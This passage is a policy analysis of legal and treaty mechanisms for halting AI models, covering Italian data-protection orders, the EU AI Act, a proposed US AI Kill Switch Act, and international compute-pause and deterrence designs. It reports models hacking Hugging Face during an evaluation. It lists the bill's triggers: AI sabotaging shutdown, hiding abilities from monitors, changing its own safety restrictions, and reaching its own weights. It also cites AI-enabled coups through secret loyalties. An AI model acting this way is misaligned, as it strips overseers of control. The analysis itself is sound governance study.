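The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026) and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma, 2026). The ruling depended almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga describe it as a point of jurisdiction and note that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR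 (cited in PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026).

The ruling came almost three years after the order that closed ChatGPT in Italy. It concerned only the fine, so no court has settled whether the order was a false halt. OpenAI could have challenged the order in court, but it got its service back sooner by negotiating, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

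The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, whose chatbot millions of people had downloaded within days of its launch. It asked the company's two Chinese entities for information on 28 January 2025 and issued an order on 30 January. The entities had replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, which Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) called entirely unsatisfactory.

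The order against DeepSeek relied on Article 3(2)(a) of the GDPR, which extends the law to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the violations, none of which concerned what the model could do. DeepSeek had published its privacy policy only in English, had not explained the legal basis for each use of data, stored the data in China without the required safeguards, and had not appointed a representative in the EU. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* also attributes the order to the opacity of DeepSeek's data practices.

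The effect inside Italy was incomplete. DeepSeek told the Garante on 29 January, before the order, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores. When the Garante checked the next day, the app was gone, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it, and disobeying it carried criminal penalties and fines. But DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, and it had no representative in the EU, so the Garante had no obvious person or office there to pursue.

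The Garante described its limit on DeepSeek as definitive, whereas the ChatGPT order had been provisional. It set no conditions for DeepSeek's return, but it opened an investigation and reserved the right to change its decision when the investigation ended. The order covered only the processing of data about people in Italy by the two companies behind DeepSeek. DeepSeek could keep serving users elsewhere, and the order did not apply to other companies or individuals who ran copies of its open-weight models.

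The two cases suggest that a regulator's legal claim matters less than whether the developer wants to stay in the market. The Garante used the same article of the GDPR against both companies. OpenAI wanted to keep doing business in Italy and complied, while DeepSeek replied that it had never entered the Italian market.

### What the EU AI Act lets the Commission do

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power designed for AI models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks, to take any of three steps "where necessary and appropriate":

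- comply with the Act's obligations on providers
- reduce a risk, if an official evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The third step must be necessary and appropriate, but it doesn't have to meet a separate test of danger. Lawyers still expect the Commission to use it only in the worst cases. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes it as a measure for serious cases. Joel Christoph of the Harvard Kennedy School, in an analysis summarised in The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*, says it is for extreme ones.

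In EU product law, withdrawing a product means keeping it from reaching more customers, and recalling it means getting it back from customers or disabling it. A developer could do either with a hosted model by refusing requests from the EU, but it could not recall an open-weight model.

Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the fine can reach 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover, and the powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A company that earned a fifth of its turnover in the EU would lose less from one maximum fine than from a year outside the market, so the fine alone might not make it withdraw a profitable model.

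These powers have been in force since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission does not appear to have used them to withdraw a model. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical discussions with providers are its first tool of choice and that it keeps its formal powers for cases where those are not enough. Its AI Office may also open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and the Commission can end the matter by making a provider's promises binding. The Act does not require this dialogue, so the Commission could legally skip it in an emergency. But the Act sets no deadline for a decision, and a regulator that prefers discussion is likely to be slower than the Garante was.

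A withdrawal under the AI Act would apply only to the EU market, because the Act concerns models supplied for distribution or use in the EU. Even a French developer such as Mistral, which is under EU jurisdiction, could keep serving customers outside the EU. To halt a developer's models worldwide, a government needs both jurisdiction over the developer and a law that covers what it does abroad.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

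The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would come closer to that. It would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do it. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had hacked Hugging Face.

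#### Which models it would cover

The bill would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. At the $2 an hour that Hyperstack charges for an H100, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 12 times what Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5 and more than three times its estimate for GPT-4. The threshold would be somewhat lower if officials also counted the experiments developers run before the final training. It would rise as computing became cheaper.

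A company would have duties under the bill only if it made such a system available to others, for instance as a hosted service, and it and its affiliates had earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out a model that a developer uses only internally and a model in its first months on the market, which had no revenue the year before. The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and could close these gaps. The factors to consider include a system's abilities, the burden on small businesses and how a developer releases a model's weights.

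#### What would trigger an order

Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. The Secretary would have to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure as well. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident.

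The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage
- a system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
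- a "loss-of-control scenario"

The last of these means that a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, undermining a monitoring mechanism and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. An incident can qualify without causing harm. A coding agent that loosened one of its own restrictions to finish a task faster might qualify, which could lead to false halts. However, the Secretary's order would have to be proportionate to the incident.

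The bill could also fail to halt a dangerous system, because it requires an incident to have already happened. A prediction by government testers that a model would soon help somebody build a weapon would not be enough. The exclusion for testing creates another gap. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the Hugging Face incident took place during an internal evaluation. The Secretary could argue that a model that had broken out was no longer in a test, because the bill's definition of red-teaming, one form of structured testing, requires a controlled environment. Still, the bill does not clearly cover the incident that made it seem urgent.

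#### Orders, fines and appeals

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. If three officials each judged danger as well as the parties in the five-party example, requiring all three to agree would cut false halts from 16 to 0.4 per cent but raise missed halts from 16 to 40 per cent. Consultation gives the Secretary more information and avoids most of the rise in missed halts, but it cannot stop a Secretary who is determined to go ahead.

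The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights, which would make a mistaken shutdown easy to reverse. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of the order, the company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review it.

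Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $7.3 billion takes in $20 million a day, so a larger company could in principle pay the fine and keep its model running. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which would be harder to ignore.

The bill does not limit a shutdown to American users, so an order to stop running a model would apply to a US developer's service worldwide. The developer's foreign rivals would keep operating. Like the two European laws, the bill would stop finished models but not the training of new ones.

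Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. In August, Lieu wanted Congress to pass it by the end of 2026 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law by early December and will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

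### A power to block training

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he extended the idea to training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so the power would apply before a model exists. The proposal is an early outline for legislation, not a bill. It also covers risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators inside companies, and a waiting period before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

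Under the blocking power described by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, government agencies, or organisations they license, would test leading models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. An agency could stop a model that reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards, including one the developer was still training for internal use. In September Amodei had also suggested limiting the computing power used to make models more capable. He now prefers ability thresholds because they reward developers for making models safer, whereas a limit on computing power would only slow developers down. Parekh calls this arrangement close to a "license to train" because the agency could act without evidence of an imminent disaster.

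Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. The outline leaves the agency to settle the hardest technical question, how to judge a model before its training is complete. Testers could examine the model at intervals but might miss abilities that appear later. If the agency relied on forecasts, it would sometimes block models that would have been harmless.

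David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models, but that smaller companies cannot afford them for each of the many custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

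The risk of regulatory capture is a serious objection to any version of these rules that applied to everyone. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 40 per cent for one earning $50 million. Anthropic would benefit if such costs kept competitors out, whatever Amodei's motives are. The objection is much weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers, such as those in the AI Kill Switch Act. But exempting everyone else would leave more AI outside the government's control, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that people can download and alter.

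VandeHei and Allen also quote Amodei's argument that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A US law could bind every American developer, which voluntary promises have not done, but it would not bind a Chinese one. Amodei intends the principles for other countries' laws too, and Parekh notes that he wants a federal law to leave US states free to go further. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the new Congress to want heavier regulation of AI but points out that a federal bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation.

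### Which of these powers are vetoes

The Italian orders, the EU's withdrawal power and the AI Kill Switch Act are all stop orders, which let a developer carry on until an official intervenes. Under a true veto, the developer would need the veto holder's consent before running anything.

| Power | Who can use it | How fast | How a company can challenge it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian data protection order | The Garante, or its president alone in urgent cases | Immediately on receipt | In an ordinary court within 30 days, or 60 from abroad | Italy |
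| EU AI Act, in force since August 2026 | European Commission | No fixed time, and discussions usually come first | In the EU's courts | EU |
| AI Kill Switch Act, not passed | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | As soon as practicable, once an incident has occurred | Request to the Secretary within 48 hours, and an appeals court within 60 days | Worldwide, for developers the US can punish |
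| Amodei's proposal, not yet a bill | A government agency | Before release or during training | A defined process, with no details yet | Developers under the law of each country that adopts it |

Amodei's proposal could become either a stop order or a veto. It would be an early stop order if the agency had to notice a dangerous training run and forbid it, and a veto if developers needed approval before training past a threshold. The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is neither, because it would end automatically. The closest a government has come to using a veto on an AI model is an export licence requirement, such as the one the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic in June 2026. Under such a requirement, the restricted activity stays illegal until the department approves it.

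When a regulator is slow, understaffed or unsure, a veto leads to false halts because harmless models wait in a queue, while a stop order leads to missed halts. A veto also makes the developer prove that a model is safe, while a stop order makes the regulator show that something is wrong, often with evidence that only the developer has.

Neither gives a single party a worldwide veto, because a veto in the United States or China would leave developers in the other country free to continue. A worldwide halt through national laws would need both governments to act, along with the government of any other country where a leading developer was based or might move.

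## Treaty designs and deterrence theory: a stop shared between states

National laws don't stop developers in other countries, so several authors have designed ways for states to share the power to halt AI. The designs differ in who must agree before AI may run and who can stop it. No group of governments has adopted one.

### Three signatures a week

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, made the proposal that comes closest to a single veto. In *d/acc* (2025), he says he would first make people and companies liable for harm from AI. If he thought the world needed something stronger, he would put a trusted chip in new industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

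Each signature would work for every device, so nobody could authorise one machine without authorising all of them. Buterin suggests that the hardware could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that no single party controls. That would make it hard to give the signatures privately to a favoured user.

Governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety laws, and this all-or-nothing rule addresses that problem. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Under his scheme, a government could not keep its army's covered chips running while everyone else's stopped. A signer also could not cut off a trade rival without cutting off its own side. But the rule makes a narrow halt impossible, because a hospital's AI hardware would stop along with a dangerous project's.

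AI runs only if all three bodies sign, so any one of them can halt it within a week by doing nothing. Restarting it requires all three to sign again. The hardware for this does not exist yet, and chips already in use would not have it.

The goal is to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical time. Such a cut would slow AI down a great deal without ending it. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 90 per cent cut undoes two and a half years of growth and a 99 per cent cut undoes five. The world may have 150 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, and a 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 million. That is 15 times the upper figure Barnett gives for training the most advanced models, although much of it might be in small or scattered machines.

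### When fewer signatures are enough

Buterin counts as an advantage that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it. That holds only if the signatures arrive every week. Suppose each body accidentally fails to sign in one week out of a thousand, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a strike, and that these failures are independent. The three bodies must produce 156 signatures a year, so the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶, or about 14 per cent.

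A k-of-n rule reduces this risk. If k of n named parties must sign for AI to keep running, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to stop it.

| Signatures needed to run | Refusals needed to halt | Chance of an accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | about 1 in 6,400 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | about 1 in 19 million |

Requiring signatures from only two of the three bodies to keep AI running almost eliminates accidental halts, but it means a single cautious body can no longer stop the systems. It also makes the arrangement easier to corrupt, since a developer that wanted to keep running would have to bribe or coerce two signers instead of three. Requiring only one signature brings back the weakest-link rule, because the least cautious body can keep AI running for everyone.

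States would probably not accept a rule that treats their votes as interchangeable. The United Nations Security Council combines a k-of-n rule with named vetoes. Most of its decisions need nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block them. A veto leaves the default in place, so one cautious permanent member could halt AI only if AI needed the Council's approval to keep running. If stopping AI required a Council vote instead, any permanent member could block the stop.

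### Codes that lock nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for hardware that stays off without a code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. Soldiers with a weapon in hand could not arm it until they received the code.

These locks differ from Buterin's scheme in two ways. One government owns the weapons and holds the codes, so it does not need a foreign body's consent. And a missing code does no harm on an ordinary day, when nobody needs to fire the weapon, whereas AI chips are in constant use.

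Ukraine's experience is closer to the case of a chip owner who depends on someone else's signature. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained on Ukrainian territory, while Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine could not readily use the warheads, but some analysts thought it could have gained control of them given time. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for security assurances and compensation. Moscow's control of the codes left time for the negotiation that settled who would have the weapons. A lock on AI chips might also leave time to negotiate, if defeating it took longer than reaching an agreement.

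### The Baruch Plan and the veto on punishment

States have argued about vetoes over a dangerous technology before. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all potentially dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Any state that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

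The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first and insisted on keeping the veto. The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never put it into effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Baruch had a good reason to oppose the veto, since a state that can veto its own punishment has little to fear from breaking the rules. But the Soviet Union expected America's allies to outvote it. Removing the veto made the plan more enforceable but less acceptable to the Soviet Union, whose agreement it needed. The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about much besides the veto, so a compromise on that point might not have saved the plan. The comparison with AI is loose, because only the United States had the bomb in 1946, while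 the United States and China both have leading AI developers.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a narrower halt than Buterin's that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computation. One figure it mentions is 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about half its estimate for GPT-4. Experts would lower the limit when a new model matched earlier ones with less computation.

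A national regulator or treaty body would decide whether to renew a chip's licence once the chip had used up its budget of calculations. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify how the members of a treaty body would vote, although the voting rule determines whether one cautious government could stop a training run. The same hardware could enforce a single member's veto, a majority vote or the decision of one powerful director.

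The proposal would combine a global register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers, audits and surprise inspections to check compliance. Governments could fine violators or deny them chips and chip-making tools. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose 191 members accept limits in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. States that stayed out of an AI agreement would similarly find it hard to buy advanced chips.

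The authors acknowledge that North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear treaty in 2003, that inspections have not prevented all proliferation, and that a developer could split a large training run into parts that each stay below the limit. Limits on the connections between chips are also becoming less effective, since researchers at Google DeepMind matched the usual results with about a hundredth of the connection speed. The plan depends on inspectors who can add up computation across many sites and on chips that enforce the rules.

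*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes that the United States, China and other countries with advanced chip factories create an international agency, which would agree with its members on limits for computation. The agency could later lower those limits to make up for better algorithms. Because this would not require a new treaty, one government would find it harder to block tighter limits by delaying negotiations.

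### The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The most detailed design comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until it is safe. They think superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction and are willing to halt progress for decades. Someone who considers that danger remote would find this far too great a sacrifice.

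#### What could run

The draft sets limits by the number of operations used in training:

- Anyone could carry out a training run below 10²² operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty could not exceed 10²³ operations.

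Kimi K2.5 used nearly six times the training compute the treaty would allow for a new model, so the treaty would rule out training a similar model from scratch. Existing models, including those with public weights, could keep running, but Scher and colleagues aim to prevent large improvements to them.

#### Who could say no

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could later add members. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, so either country could block a run alone. The ban on larger runs would also last until both countries agreed to relax it. In an emergency, the director of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries consented.

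The veto could also protect a state suspected of cheating. A surprise inspection would need the consent of every council member, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could also veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including an order to power down chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Baruch had tried to stop states from using a veto to protect themselves in this way.

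The draft partly answers this by having each country run its own intelligence effort and receive all the technical body's data. Refusing an inspection would itself look suspicious. Any member with credible evidence of a serious violation could also act without the council's prior approval, beginning with sanctions and using sabotage or military force only as a last resort. The council would review the action afterwards. Against a superpower, the treaty would ultimately rely on deterrence rather than a vote.

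#### Finding the chips and watching the research

Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the paper's calculation, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so smaller clusters would be too slow for a banned run.

The authors think intelligence agencies could easily find sites with 100,000 chips and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. A small hidden cluster could still run a finished model, so this kind of detection supports a halt to training much better than a halt to all AI.

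An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), breaks verification into three tasks: finding computing hardware, confirming that known hardware is not doing a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. The report assumes governments already want to cooperate. Most of the Compute Pause Button's mechanisms come from MIRI's work, so the similarity between the two designs does not show that separate teams reached the same conclusion.

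Limits on hardware would also weaken as algorithms improved, sometimes in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The draft would therefore ban research that made general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential, so inspectors could interview many of them.

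*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which builds on the draft treaty, considers how inspectors could check such a ban. It notes that researchers need computing power to test ideas and that few people can currently advance the field. It also predicts that AI will take over more of the research. If that happens, interviews will reveal less, and inspectors will have to pay more attention to how chips are used.

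#### States that stay out or leave

Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-Chinese pause that did not bind others might gain a couple of years. The treaty would therefore deny chips and chip-making equipment to states outside it, although those states could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Members could also take the same measures against an outsider as against a violator, including force.

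A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. North Korea's departure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a determined government might refuse. Under a stronger option, the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters. This would give both a veto over running AI as well as training it, but mistaken or hostile use could destroy hardware worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The draft omits this option in favour of milder deterrents.

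### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that, even without a treaty, great powers can already veto one another's most dangerous AI projects. A country that races to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to dominate the others. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and the paper also argues that a large AI project is much easier to sabotage than to protect. A government that expects sabotage therefore has little to gain from racing.

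Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state can expect to lose its AI project to sabotage if any rival finds the risk unacceptable. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which a nuclear attack would bring an equally devastating reply. Any one state capable of sabotage can therefore veto a project. The sabotage is aimed at bids for superintelligence and would leave everyday AI services running.

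Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would work, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. The inspections and threat of force in the MIRI draft are meant to answer this objection. The two positions overlap, since Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend inspections and off-switches that states would control jointly. They expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence but do not intend it to last for decades.

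#### Detection and red lines

A government can stop only the projects it knows about. Scher and colleagues' estimates suggest that a rival would notice the largest data centres, but photographs would not reveal a better algorithm. Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on espionage at first. They suggest that AI inspectors might later examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it complied, though they call this idea speculative. They class surveillance of rival projects as a "wicked" problem, one that has no permanent solution and needs constant adjustment.

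Even a well-informed government would have to decide when a project had gone too far. AI systems become more capable by degrees, without a clear signal like a nuclear explosion, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. Their fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations is easy to understand but only loosely related to danger. Without an agreed limit, the most alarmed state decides when to act, and the unilateralist's curse makes needless sabotage more likely as more states gain the means. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to distinguish acceptable projects from threatening ones in advance and to publicize their readiness to act.

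#### Escalation

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence could prevent an AI race but objects that it relies on the threat of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects well against sabotage, the only credible threat left would be a missile attack, and the paper considers that situation dangerously unstable. Better security against thieves and hackers could therefore make the standoff between states more dangerous.

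Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They recommend placing large data centres far from cities, agreeing on the steps of escalation and promising not to fortify AI projects. They compare that promise to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The United States left that treaty in 2002, so such an agreement can last for decades but may still end when one side withdraws.

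The designs also differ in how easily somebody could correct a mistake.

| Design | What it could stop | Who could stop it alone | After a mistaken stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's signatures | All covered AI hardware | Any of the three bodies | Chips restart once all three sign |
| Compute Pause Button | Training above a limit | The licensing body, under an unspecified voting rule | The body renews the licences |
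| MIRI draft treaty | Medium-sized training runs | US or Chinese inspectors | Training starts once both approve |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | A rival's bid for superintelligence | Any state able to sabotage it | The owner repairs the damage and may retaliate |

Sabotaging AI systems on a false alarm could start a war, so a state would need much stronger evidence to justify sabotage than withholding a signature for a week.

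American and Chinese companies have kept releasing stronger models since Hendrycks and colleagues published their argument in March 2025, so the threat of sabotage has evidently not stopped ordinary progress at the frontier. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that no government has yet made the kind of bid for dominance they had in mind. But that makes their theory hard to test, because an observer cannot easily tell a government deterred by the threat of sabotage from one that never planned such a bid.

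### What a trial or a negotiation could settle

Reading a draft closely can expose a flaw such as the veto over inspections, and a model can show how the risk of accidental halts depends on the voting rule, but neither can supply the actual failure rate. Three bodies could measure it by signing for a small group of test chips. A year of weekly signing without a miss would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that each body's failure rate was below about 6 per cent, which would not rule out frequent halts. Hourly signing would produce about 3,000 signatures from each body in 18 weeks and could lower that limit to one in a thousand, though so short a trial might miss rare events such as a strike.

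Governments could test detection by asking inspectors to find clusters that a host country had deliberately left off its register. They could not safely test deterrence, since a real trial would mean attacking a rival's project. War games can show how officials reason about whether to attack, but people may act differently when the danger is real.

Only negotiation can show which vetoes states would accept. Scher and colleagues concluded in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt, and suggested starting with transparency and building up to the full treaty. The two countries have already reached one small agreement about AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that a human, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Center for American Progress' *The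 U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both governments to discuss the speed of AI development at their September talks.

The 2024 agreement did not require either country to give the other any power over its computers. A shared halt would require both to do so, and each would have to trust its rival to use the veto only against a real danger.

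## Political evidence: who gains power and how others respond

Governments have good reason not to trust one party with this power, because a party that can stop AI in an emergency can also stop it for its own advantage, or threaten to. The same problem arose earlier in banking and telecommunications, and political scientists have a theory of how states exploit this kind of control.

### Weaponised interdependence

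Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how ordinary business gives some states power over others. They treat the world economy as a set of networks that link companies. Newcomers tend to connect to the companies that already have the most links, partly because a service is more useful when more people use it. A few hubs therefore come to handle most of the traffic, although their owners built them for business, not for governments. For instance, banks in most countries send one another payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium.

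A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs jurisdiction over the hub and an institution able to give the orders. The United States and its allies together had both over SWIFT. By itself, the EU had jurisdiction but no strong financial regulator, so it could use SWIFT only when all its members agreed on sanctions. On the internet, the United States could collect vast amounts of information, but it had no institution that could make American companies cut other countries off.

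AI has hubs at most layers of its supply chain, and the US government has become better at using them. In August 2020 it threatened to cut Taiwanese and South Korean companies off from American software and equipment if they kept supplying Huawei. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, cites this as an example of the power the United States gets from its lead in chip design. In June 2026 a single letter made Anthropic withdraw two models from foreigners, though lawyers doubt that the order was legal. Farrell and Newman had found no comparable power over internet companies seven years earlier.

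Chip tracking would add a means of surveillance, known as the panopticon effect. Kellerman argues that tracking would transfer enormous power to the United States, because officials could demand location data from chip companies and, in a war, might order them to disable chips. The records that help investigators find smuggled chips would also show how much computing power each ally had.

The theory implies that a state will use a hub for its own ends, and the record so far fits that. The US government has used chip controls to stay ahead of China, and China has used minerals to win trade concessions. The June 2026 order came closest to a cautious halt, since officials cited the danger of hacking, but even that order would have let Americans keep using both models. Fear of losing control of AI has not yet led any government to stop it for everyone, including its own citizens and army. This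 record is only a modest test of the theory, because governments have had few clear occasions to order such a halt.

### Coercion of dependants

Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another nation. The June order fits this definition poorly, because the United States asked foreign governments for nothing in return. If Lutnick's account is right, the clearest case came in 2025, when China held back materials until the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip. Companies can have this power too. The article's example is Elon Musk, who could affect the fighting in Ukraine by turning the Starlink satellite service on or off.

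A supplier can have leverage over its buyers even if it can't remotely shut down what it sold them. Kellerman quotes later reporting by Farrell and Newman that the American F-35 fighter has no kill switch, but that its foreign owners need constant maintenance, software updates and intelligence, which the United States could withhold.

The June episode is weak evidence of how much harm a hostile cut-off could do, because users had had Fable 5 for only three days when they lost it. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen was more concerned about the future. He argues in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI is woven into the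 economy, so a cut-off during a diplomatic conflict could do serious economic damage once businesses can't function without it. Nolan cites official figures showing that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing.

### Entrenchment of the holder

A holder could also use a halt to make its own position permanent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a small group or even one person uses AI to seize control of a state. Even dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. AI that could replace them would remove this check if it obeyed only one leader, or if somebody had given it a secret loyalty that testers missed. A few people might also gain exclusive access to AI that outperforms human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and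 weapons design. By the paper's calculation, the largest company could run between a million and 10 billion such systems if AI matched the efficiency of the human brain by 2030. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000.

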